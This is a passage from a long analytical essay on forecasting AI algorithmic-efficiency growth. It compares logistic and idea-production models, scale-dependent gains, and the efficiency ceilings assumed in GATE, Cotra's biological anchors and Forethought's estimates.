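| 9 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 3.45 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3.95 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

From year 3 to year 12, efficiency grows at an almost constant 2.1-fold a year, although the gains from each technique speed up and then fade. The product model of Ge and colleagues can't produce such steady growth, because its components are logistic in the raw multiplier. The total then levels off because no fifth technique arrives. By year 9, the fourth technique has improved efficiency by only 12%, so a forecaster looking at the total couldn't tell whether it would stop at 1,000-fold or continue to 10,000-fold.

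The steady rise depends on the supply of techniques. If the first technique brought a factor of ten and each later one brought half as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the total gain would never exceed two orders of magnitude. If every technique brought a factor of ten but the wait between them kept doubling, growth would keep slowing without reaching a ceiling. If each technique delivered its gain in one year instead of four, efficiency would rise in steps, with flat stretches of about two years that could each be mistaken for a lasting plateau. The pause in the NanoGPT records in early 2025 looked much like one of these flat stretches.

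A forecaster needs a dated record of what each technique contributed, not just the total, to recognise this pattern. METR's classification of the speedrun records is one example.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* tries to recover the separate curves from the total. Its formula adds several logistics:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each curve has a height aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ, which is the inverse of the rate k. The main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. A second series counts AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, but neither series measures efficiency.

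The fit to the total number of systems has three curves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024 and heights of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. The paper concludes that AI is now developing at its fastest and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. The count of papers also gives a midpoint in 2024. But by the fit's parameters, the third curve had reached only about 42% of its height when the data ended, so its ceiling is as uncertain as any other estimated before the inflection point.

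Fits to separate parts of the data are inconsistent with the fit to the total. The latest curve has its midpoint in 2017 for academic systems, 2021 for joint projects and 2022 for industry. If these groups made up the total, its growth would have peaked by 2022 rather than in 2024. Systems from other developers may explain some of the difference.

The paper takes its number of curves from the three booms in the usual history of AI, not from a statistical test. It compares the three curves with a single logistic but not with two curves or four. It also compares them with a formula that physicists developed for financial bubbles, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The scores are practically tied, at 168.6 for the three curves and 168.9 for the bubble formula. In its usual form, the bubble formula describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date instead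 of levelling off.

A better test wouldn't solve the problem either, because a curve that has barely begun hardly improves the fit to past data, so any penalty for extra parameters will exclude it. In year 9 of the example above, a statistical test would almost certainly reject the fourth technique. The forecast for 2035 to 2040 therefore assumes that no fourth wave is coming. If growth continued past 2040, the model could fit it by adding a fourth wave.

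### Gains that depend on scale

Measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody improves the algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They treat a new method's advantage as a function of scale. If the old method needs computation C to reach a given performance, the new one needs C/f(C). The gain is scale-dependent if f changes with C and scale-invariant if it doesn't.

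Ablation experiments replace a modern component of a model with an older one and measure how much more computation the model then needs. One set of ablations used a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Better ways to encode word order, normalise the network's values and adjust its parameters each improved efficiency by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, while other changes brought less than 1.2. Multiplying these factors overstates the combined gain. Reverting four components together increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33, compared with 3.43 if their separate effects had multiplied, probably because the older parts work better with each other than in a modern network.

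At this size, the modern Transformer was also only 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. With other innovations from the literature included, the total efficiency gain for small models stays below 100-fold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 11 million for the LSTMs. They fitted the part of the loss that training can reduce with a power law:

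L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

In a later revision of the paper, the exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for one with the older components, so the upgrades since 2017 bring almost the same gain at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is 0.067, so its loss falls more slowly as computation grows and it drops further behind. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, summarises the results and puts the Transformer's advantage at about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. The extrapolated advantage is 91-fold at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017.

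The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule about how to use additional computation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of it for larger models and relatively little for more training text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, this correction improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.2 at 10²⁰, but by about 7 at 10²³.

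Extrapolated to the size of real training runs, these results accounted for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain was 21,400-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 846, about two-thirds of the gain in orders of magnitude, and the better scaling rule contributed a factor of nearly 10, a little under a quarter.

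The later revision lowers the 6,930-fold gain to 3,360-fold, and that figure is still very uncertain. The largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and for 2025 the researchers extrapolated to 2 × 10²³, about two million times as many. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed at its measured value. There is also little published work on training LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

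#### The same history at two scales

Two hypothetical laboratories switch from LSTMs to Transformers on the same day and never change their algorithms again. The first always trains with 10¹⁵ operations, so it gains a factor of 6 at once and nothing afterwards. The second also starts at 10¹⁵ but reaches 10¹⁷ after four years, by which time its advantage over an LSTM is 28-fold. Its efficiency has grown by 47% a year since the switch when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a Transformer.

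Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for the largest training runs, whose computation has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate of growth, the efficiency of a fixed modern recipe appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM and by 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer. Forethought reports that with computation fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 shrinks to 155-fold, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the original switch to Transformers, so progress since then has been even slower.

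Under this mechanism, efficiency grows exponentially as long as computation does. If the logarithm of computation follows a logistic curve, the logarithm of efficiency follows a logistic curve with the same inflection date, and its ceiling depends on budgets and electricity rather than on ideas.

Researchers can test whether efficiency gains depend on scale by training an old and a new method at several scales, as Gundlach's team did, or by comparing models from different years that used the same amount of computation. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that the dataset from a study led by Anson Ho should in principle allow the second comparison, because it includes models of many sizes after 2018. But the commenter conceded that date and computation are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho has since discussed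 the problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and according to Byrnes, he mostly agrees with the point about scale.

The scale-dependent share could be even larger than these experiments suggest. Gundlach's team credited mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, with a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain was larger and increased with scale. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Forethought's author also suspects that reinforcement learning works much better in large models, but knows of no conclusive evidence. Some methods may help less as scale increases. One study found that filtering training data helps small runs but that very large ones do best without it.

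Forecasters could draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Slower past progress at fixed computation is a reason to expect slower progress if computation stops growing. But Forethought points out that the past may be a poor guide, since each new scale could make different improvements available. Larger runs would also make those improvements easier to find. A method that is 100 times better stands out even when its first version is badly tuned, whereas one that is 20% better may lose to a well-tuned older method.

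### Optimisations that reach a limit

Byrnes argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress can't continue exponentially. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule, have contributed less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He separately classes adapting training to particular chips as "optimizations". These have limits, because a processor can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. He thinks optimizations might make a crude first version 20 times faster and a version with months of work behind it perhaps 3 times faster, but neither could keep improving tenfold every two years.

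New chips restart this work, so it produces a series of short S-curves. Much of the effort only offsets losses. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might fall from 60% to 40% before its engineers restore it to 60%. That recovery is a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who multiplied it by the growth in chips would overstate the growth in usable capacity, because the share only returned to its earlier level.

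One critic of Byrnes's post listed the share of peak chip capacity that large training runs had achieved: 30% in a 2019 test on one chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The highest figure on the list was 55%. These figures support Byrnes's point that gains from better use of chips have a limit, but they imply that such gains contributed less than 2-fold to the past trend, so reaching the limit would hardly slow it.

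The critic disagreed more strongly about learning algorithms. Gundlach's team had tested six innovations, but recent models with published methods use dozens of others. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher also matched two later model families on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the computation. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much book text, which could explain the difference. A member of Gundlach's team added that many of the newer methods fell outside the period the paper covers.

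Part of the dispute is over definitions. Another commenter thought post-training should count as efficiency, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. Byrnes considers it important but leaves it out of his 10-fold figure, while MIRI's far higher estimate includes it.

Better data may account for the largest remaining part of the progress. Byrnes divided the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from data. He chose these numbers to be plausible, so their agreement with the total proves little. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) separates the effects of models and data directly, by combining model recipes and training texts from 2019 to 2025. The post attributes most of the gain to the texts, though it says concluding that work on models mattered much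 less would be naive. If data is the main source, progress is limited by how much better training text can become, which experiments on network design can't measure.

### Slower growth in research inputs

Efficiency growth can also slow when research effort stops accelerating, even if many good ideas remain. Economists have a standard equation for the production of ideas, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply to AI:

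dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the research input. The exponent λ determines how much extra input helps, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

Growth is steady only if the right-hand side stays constant, which requires E^λ to grow as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore:

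growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If β is positive, exponential progress requires exponential growth in inputs. In the simplest case, λ and β both equal 1, so each year's research adds to efficiency in proportion to that year's input. Suppose input and efficiency have both tripled every year for five years. The table shows how efficiency changes if input then keeps tripling, grows only 1.7-fold a year, or stays at its current level.

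| Year | Input keeps tripling | Input grows 1.7-fold a year | Input stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| 6 | 729 | 599 | 510 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 1,215 | 777 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 2,282 | 1,044 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7,333 | 1,578 |

In the last column, the yearly multiple falls from 3 to 2.1, then 1.5, then 1.3, even though efficiency has no ceiling and rises by 267 every year for as long as the research continues. On a logarithmic graph, this looks very much like the top of an S-curve. The three-point formula for a logistic, applied to years 6, 8 and 10, gives a ceiling of about 2,090, which efficiency would pass around year 12.

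A higher β makes the bend sharper but doesn't create a ceiling. With constant input, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), so when β is 2, it grows as the square root of time.

A forecaster needs data on research inputs to test for this mechanism. If the equation still predicts progress correctly after input growth slows, with λ and β unchanged, there is no need to assume that ideas are running out.

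#### A model of slower computation

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the equation to forecast METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that only the computation available for experiments limits algorithmic research. Under these assumptions, slower growth in computation slows the growth of both training runs and algorithmic efficiency. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total computation, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation.

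Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models of different sizes share the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how each model divided its computation between size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. The test covers only the benefit of training computation, so it can't show that experiments are the limiting factor in algorithmic research. Steady growth in both computation and horizons since 2018 can't show this either.

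The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which computation grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. On this path, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow growth. Allowing for the slight levelling off among the largest models increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

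The forecast dates are probably already too late, because METR's measurements in 2026 were well above the trend from which the forecast starts. But growth in computation had not slowed by then, so those measurements provide little evidence about the effect of a slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about experiments is contestable. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input, using estimated figures for OpenAI and assuming that its staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers changes the result so little because most of the effect comes from the size of the training runs.

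#### What automated research would change

AI researchers would matter more than human ones because their number could grow with efficiency itself. In the version of the equation with labour, the research input is:

E^(1−α) × L^α

L is the amount of labour and α its share. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so that L is proportional to A. If the number of chips is fixed, the growth rate becomes:

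(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires α × (λ/β) to be greater than 1. The estimates for OpenAI are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which multiply to 0.64. With these estimates, automated research with fixed chips would not cause self-sustaining acceleration, but the slowdown would be much milder. If β equals 1, efficiency would eventually grow in proportion to t^2.75 rather than t.

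The result is very sensitive to α. If labour were the only input, the product would be 0.95, close enough to the threshold that a small error could reverse it. If experimental computation is the only limiting input, as in the main model, α is zero and additional AI researchers have no effect. That assumption rules out a runaway acceleration, so the model can't be evidence against one.

Early signs suggest that AI is already raising research output. A July 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier. But more code doesn't necessarily mean faster algorithmic progress. Training data could be another bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration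 but not stop it.

### Telling the causes apart

A logistic in calendar time can fit all of these slowdowns. It fits exactly when the last technique has no successor or when the growth of computation is itself logistic, and it fits closely over several years when research inputs stop growing. Its parameters are the same whatever the cause, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if computation began to grow quickly again, which depends greatly on the cause.

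| Cause of the slowdown | Evidence besides the curve | Effect of faster growth in computation |
|---|---|---|
| No successor to the last technique | Steady research effort yields less and less at every scale | Little or none until someone finds a new technique |
| Scale-dependent gains | Models of a fixed size were improving slowly even before the slowdown | Measured efficiency rises at once, with no new ideas |
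| Slower research inputs | Progress per unit of effort follows its earlier pattern | Growth recovers gradually as experiments produce results |

Several causes can slow progress at once. Slower growth in computation would reduce both scale-dependent gains and the supply of experiments, and both effects would bend the efficiency curve at about the same date. Training an old method at a larger scale would help to separate the two effects, because any advantage it gains over an even older method can't come from new research.

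The cause also affects what policy can achieve. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Forethought argues that if most gains are scale-dependent, progress under the cap would be slower than threefold a year, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Restricting research while computation kept growing would be less effective than expected, because larger training runs would make the remaining improvements easier to find.

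## Ceilings assumed in long-range models

A forecaster who can't identify a ceiling from the data can base one on other evidence. The forecaster can either fix the ceiling at a single value or use a probability distribution, which weights each possible ceiling by how plausible it seems. Long-range models of AI use both approaches, and their ceilings differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. These ceilings are based on past progress, theoretical minimums, comparisons with the human brain, and a good deal of guesswork.

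### Three arguments for GATE's limit

*GATE* measures software efficiency relative to the start of 2025. Its text sets the maximum at 100,000 times that level, although its table of parameters gives a default of 10,000. Users can choose any value from 50 to 100,000,000. *GATE* calls the parameter "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments for it.

The first estimates the smallest training run that could master ImageNet. According to a theoretical result, a smooth function needs at least n × d parameters to fit n examples that vary in d dimensions. *GATE* sets n at 1,000, one for each class of image, and d at 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. Each image consists of about 4,000 small patches, which the paper assumes better algorithms could cut to 400, so 1,000 images supply 400,000 pieces of data. The usual formula for training computation then gives:

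6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10¹¹ operations

ViT-Huge/14, a leading image model, needed 4 × 10²¹ operations to reach 89% accuracy, more than ten orders of magnitude above the calculated minimum. This minimum assumes that a network could learn each class from a single image. If the network had to fit all 1.28 million training images, the minimum would be 1.6 million times higher, and the gap would shrink to about 4.4 orders of magnitude.

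The second argument compares AI with the brain. Ajeya Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life. Tom Davidson's 2023 model has a median estimate of 10³⁶ operations for training an AI that matches human abilities in general. If the brain shows what is possible, training efficiency could improve by 12 orders of magnitude.

The third argument extrapolates from past progress. Efficiency in vision and language grew by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four orders of magnitude since 2014. *GATE* describes another four orders of magnitude as more likely than not. The starting date matters because counting from AlexNet in 2012 would give about five.

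The three arguments therefore point to about ten, twelve and four orders of magnitude. The chosen maximum is close to the lowest, which is the only one that relies on the efficiency record itself. A forecaster who treated this ceiling as independent evidence and then fitted a curve to the same record would be using the data twice. Epoch AI's documentation for the model counts better training data as part of software efficiency, but none of the three arguments includes an estimate of how much the data could improve.

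### How the limit enters the equations

The model multiplies the growth rate of efficiency S by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches its maximum:

(dS/dt) / S = g × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

S₀ is the starting level, and g is the rate at which efficiency would grow without a ceiling. Growth falls to half of g when efficiency has covered half the orders of magnitude between S₀ and the maximum. If g is constant, efficiency follows a Gompertz curve. With a ceiling of 100,000 and an initial growth rate of 3x per year, the remaining distance in orders of magnitude shrinks by about 9% a year.

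In the full model, g is not constant. It follows the equation for the production of ideas that Whitfill and colleagues use, with φ in place of β and research spending I as the input:

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

With the model's values of 0.32 for φ and 0.14 for λ, a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts g to 23% of its starting value if spending stays constant. Keeping g at its original level would require spending to grow about 37,000-fold, from the model's $5 billion a year to about $186 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

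As a result, the choice of ceiling can matter less than it appears to. If research spending stayed at $5 billion a year, the model's parameters imply that efficiency would at first grow fast enough to double in a year. Over ten years, it would rise 39-fold with no ceiling, 31-fold with a ceiling of 100 million and 26-fold with a ceiling of 100,000. Only the lowest ceiling, 50, makes a large difference, reducing the gain to 13-fold. The ceiling matters more in the model's own scenarios because spending rises in them.

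### When the trend would reach the ceiling

A simpler calculation leaves out the slowdown. If efficiency multiplies by r every year, it reaches a given ceiling in log(ceiling) ÷ log(r) years. The table uses yearly gains of 3-fold and 6-fold, both within the range of published estimates.

| Ceiling (start of 2025 = 1) | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
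| 100,000 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| 100 million | 16.8 | 10.3 |

The highest ceiling is two million times the lowest, but if efficiency triples every year, the trend reaches it only 13 years later. Each factor of ten in the ceiling adds about 2.1 years. The growth rate affects the date just as much. Raising it from 3-fold to 6-fold a year brings the date for the 100,000 ceiling forward by four years, about as much as lowering the ceiling a hundredfold.

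If algorithmic efficiency grew 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it would have passed the lowest ceiling in September 2026. That guess is too uncertain to rule out a ceiling of 50, but the bottom of the range of assumed ceilings now looks hard to defend.

These dates are too early for any curve that levels off gradually, because growth slows before the curve reaches its ceiling. A logistic with a baseline of zero, for example, has lost half its growth rate by the midpoint. The next table compares three such curves with steady growth. All start at 1, triple yearly at first, and have a ceiling of 100,000. The logistic in the logarithm has its inflection point at the start, and the last column holds g constant.

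| Years from the start | Steady tripling | Logistic in the multiplier | Logistic in the logarithm | *GATE*'s ceiling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 242 | 166 | 79 |
| 10.5 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 6,400 | 1,450 |
| 20 | above the ceiling | 100,000 | 61,000 | 18,000 |

When steady growth would reach the ceiling, the logistic in the multiplier is at half of it and needs two more years to reach 90%. The other two curves are still far below, and they differ noticeably from steady growth after only five years. A forecaster who has chosen a ceiling therefore still has to decide how early the slowdown begins. In this example, that decision changes the level after ten and a half years by a factor of 35.

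### Cotra's caps

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI system with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The "anchors" are biological reference points for the computation that training would take with 2020 algorithms. According to Epoch AI's summary, the estimates range from about 10²⁸ operations, based on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

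Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a cap. The cap depended on the anchor, an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 algorithms. Cotra reasoned, as quoted in a comparison Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, that if little computation would be enough, those algorithms must already be fairly close to the best possible, which leaves less room for improvement. The cap should be higher if they would need an enormous amount, because they must then be very inefficient.

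Tying the ceiling to the anchor is a sensible way to keep the assumptions consistent, which a single fixed ceiling for every scenario would not do. But the ceiling then depends on another highly uncertain number, since the anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude. Observed progress also can't raise or lower the ceiling directly, because a forecaster first has to decide which anchor the progress supports.

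The assumed growth rate turned out to be the weaker assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the forecast using a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the forecast and Davidson's later version with Epoch AI data. Both models assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but the data suggested about 200%, or a tripling. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

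Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about" algorithmic progress. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet series, with its halving time of 16 months. She lengthened that time because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of AlexNet, an easy target on which progress looks slow. That choice explains about half of the error. Measured in orders of magnitude, a 16-month halving time, or growth of 68% a year, is twice as fast as Cotra's pace, and a yearly tripling is about twice as fast again.

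The error also changes the effect of the caps. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, a hundredfold gain takes 13 to 20 years, so a cap at that level would hardly affect a forecast for the 2020s. If efficiency triples every year, the same gain takes just over four years. Six years of tripling since 2020 would be a gain of more than 700-fold, so a hundredfold cap would already be wrong. A forecast that corrects the growth rate but keeps the same cap could therefore plateau too early.

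### Human learning and the guesses beyond it

Forethought's ceilings are much higher than the one in *GATE*. They combine the gap between AI training and human learning with possible improvements on human learning itself, and these two parts have very different support.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the first part at about five orders of magnitude. It starts from the same 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning. It then assumes that the step from GPT-4 to a future GPT-6 will be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which puts GPT-6's training at 10²⁹ operations. If each of the model's operations is about as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning.

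A few months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) made a similar comparison for the first AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. It assumed that training this AI would take 10²⁸ operations, which gives a gap of four orders of magnitude. It then widened this estimate to a range of two to six.

In its brain argument, *GATE* uses the same figure for human learning but gets a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, because it assumes that human-level AI needs 10³⁶ operations instead of 10²⁸ or 10²⁹. The result therefore depends mostly on how much computation such an AI is forecast to need. If human-level AI arrives sooner and with less computation than people expect, the gap is smaller, and by this measure software has less room to improve.

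For the second part, Forethought lists ways in which AI training could be more efficient than human learning and guesses a range for each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10× |
| Better-quality data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
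| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between minds | 3–10× |

Multiplying all the low values gives almost four orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Forethought considers 14 extremely high and lowers it to 10, since some of the gains may overlap.

The first row has by far the widest range. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one a second. The Chinchilla rule for language models is about 20 data points per parameter, two million times the brain's ratio. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network with more data could match a person while using four to five orders of magnitude less computation. But nobody has shown that it does, and Forethought accepts that the best balance for a brain could be completely different. Without this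 row, the product of the high values falls from 14 orders of magnitude to 9.

Some of the other rows are based on an argument but no measurement. For example, evolution can't redesign an organism from scratch, so the brain's learning algorithm is probably not the best one possible. This is a good argument that some improvement is possible, but it is no reason to choose a factor of 30 over 3 or 300.

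Adding the two parts gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude in the earlier note (midpoint 12) and 6 to 16 in the later paper. These ranges can't be compared directly with the ceiling in *GATE*, partly because they start from future systems instead of 2025 software. If automated AI research arrives at the start of 2030 and efficiency triples every year until then, the later range becomes roughly 8.4 to 18.4 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level, so all of it exceeds the highest ceiling in *GATE*.

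Forethought's estimate and the ImageNet argument also concern different kinds of gain. The first is how far software could raise capability with fixed training computation, and the second is how little computation could produce a fixed result. The first is more useful for forecasting capability, but the efficiency series available for curve fitting mostly measure the second.

Forethought also mentions, as a reason for doubt, that a ceiling of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is far beyond any gain researchers have observed. The largest gain Epoch AI has documented is about two orders of magnitude, for matching GPT-2 over three years.

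#### What the ceiling does in the simulations

Forethought's simulations draw a ceiling at random for each run, with every value between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude equally likely. The other important parameter, r, is the product α × (λ/β) from the equation for automated research, so progress accelerates only while r is above 1. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling.

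The median starting value of r is 1.2, so it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for just under two of them and slows down over the other nine. A Gompertz curve also slows gradually over most of its path.

The assumed ceiling also helps determine the starting value of r. Forethought first estimates 1.7, then subtracts 0.5 because efficiency will be closer to the ceiling by 2030. That subtraction assumes that the ceiling is currently ten orders of magnitude away. If it were five away, the same method would subtract about 1.0, and r would start at roughly 0.7. At that value, the model would predict that the pace of automated research falls from the beginning instead of accelerating.

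With these inputs, the simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance for ten years. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers and that the distance to the ceiling is an especially uncertain input.

### Optimal algorithms in computer science

Unlike the estimates above, some results in computer science are proofs. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liu and others that compared the best known algorithms for about a hundred standard problems with the theoretical minimum. About half were already asymptotically optimal, which means that no algorithm's running time can grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. An earlier survey of 113 problems found that algorithms for around half had historically improved only minimally,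 while those for 30 to 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware under Moore's law.

The result transfers poorly to machine learning, so it does not show that the field has an even chance of being near its limit. Asymptotic optimality concerns only how running time grows and ignores constant factors. If one program takes 100 steps per item and another takes 2, theorists put both in the same class, although the second is 50 times faster. The lowest ceiling in *GATE* leaves room for a 50-fold improvement in total.

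The proofs also depend on an exact definition of the problem, and Hernandez and Brown pointed out that neural network training lacks one. A language model only has to do well on the text it is likely to receive, and it doesn't need the right answer for every possible input.

Accepting approximate answers can greatly raise the limit on efficiency. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of places. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. Li and colleagues report that an algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes if a route up to 50% longer than the best is good enough. A forecast that used the exact algorithm's limit as a ceiling for useful route planning would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude.

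Such gains are uncommon, however. Li and colleagues studied 118 problems and found that approximation had significantly improved the theoretical running time of only about a fifth of them. Most improvements were either negligible or enormous, with very few in between. They infer that if few standard problems have approximate methods with guaranteed accuracy, many functions that neural networks learn will probably lack such guarantees too. This is a reason to doubt how reliable the networks will be on those problems, but it provides little evidence about how much computation it takes to train them.

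Training also differs from running an algorithm on a fixed input, such as a list to be sorted, because developers can write, filter or generate better training text. No existing proof limits how much computation this could save.

### Combining a prior with weak data

A forecaster who uses outside evidence doesn't have to ignore the efficiency record. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(ceiling | data) ∝ P(ceiling) × P(data | ceiling)

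The first term on the right is the prior, the probability that the forecaster gives each ceiling before looking at the data. The second is the likelihood, how well each ceiling predicts the data. If every ceiling predicts the data about equally well, the updated probabilities are almost the same as the prior.

Present data give a forecaster little basis for choosing between ceilings. Suppose efficiency has tripled every year, and a forecaster has six yearly measurements, ending in 2025, with errors of 26%. The forecaster assumes that the efficiency multiplier follows a logistic curve and considers ceilings of 50, 100,000 and 100 million times the 2025 level. Even with the lowest ceiling, efficiency has reached only 2% of its limit, so the bend in the curve is far too small to detect. The data would typically change the odds between the lowest and highest ceilings by about 4%. If the forecaster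 initially gave each ceiling a probability of one third, the data would change those probabilities by about one percentage point.

The table shows the ten-year forecasts of three people who see the same data but start from different priors.

| Prior for 50 / 100,000 / 100 million | Median gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 50× |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 37,000× |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 59,000× |

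The first and third forecasts differ by a factor of more than 1,000, entirely because of their priors. A reader who saw only the final forecast, described as "fitted to the data", could not know this.

New data would eventually change the forecasts, but mostly by ruling out low ceilings. If efficiency tripled every year for four more years, it would reach 81 times the starting level, which would practically rule out the ceiling of 50. The person who began with equal probabilities for the three ceilings would then give about 50% to each of the remaining two. The ratio between those two probabilities would be unchanged from the original prior, and it would take about a decade in total before a bend in the curve could distinguish the two ceilings.

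A prior that looks neutral can strongly favor high ceilings. Giving equal probability to every value between 50 and 100,000,000 puts 99.9% of the probability above 100,000, because nearly all of the range lies there. Giving equal probability to every order of magnitude puts only about 48% above 100,000. This is more sensible for a quantity that grows by multiplication, but the result still depends on the two ends of the range, which are guesses in *GATE*.

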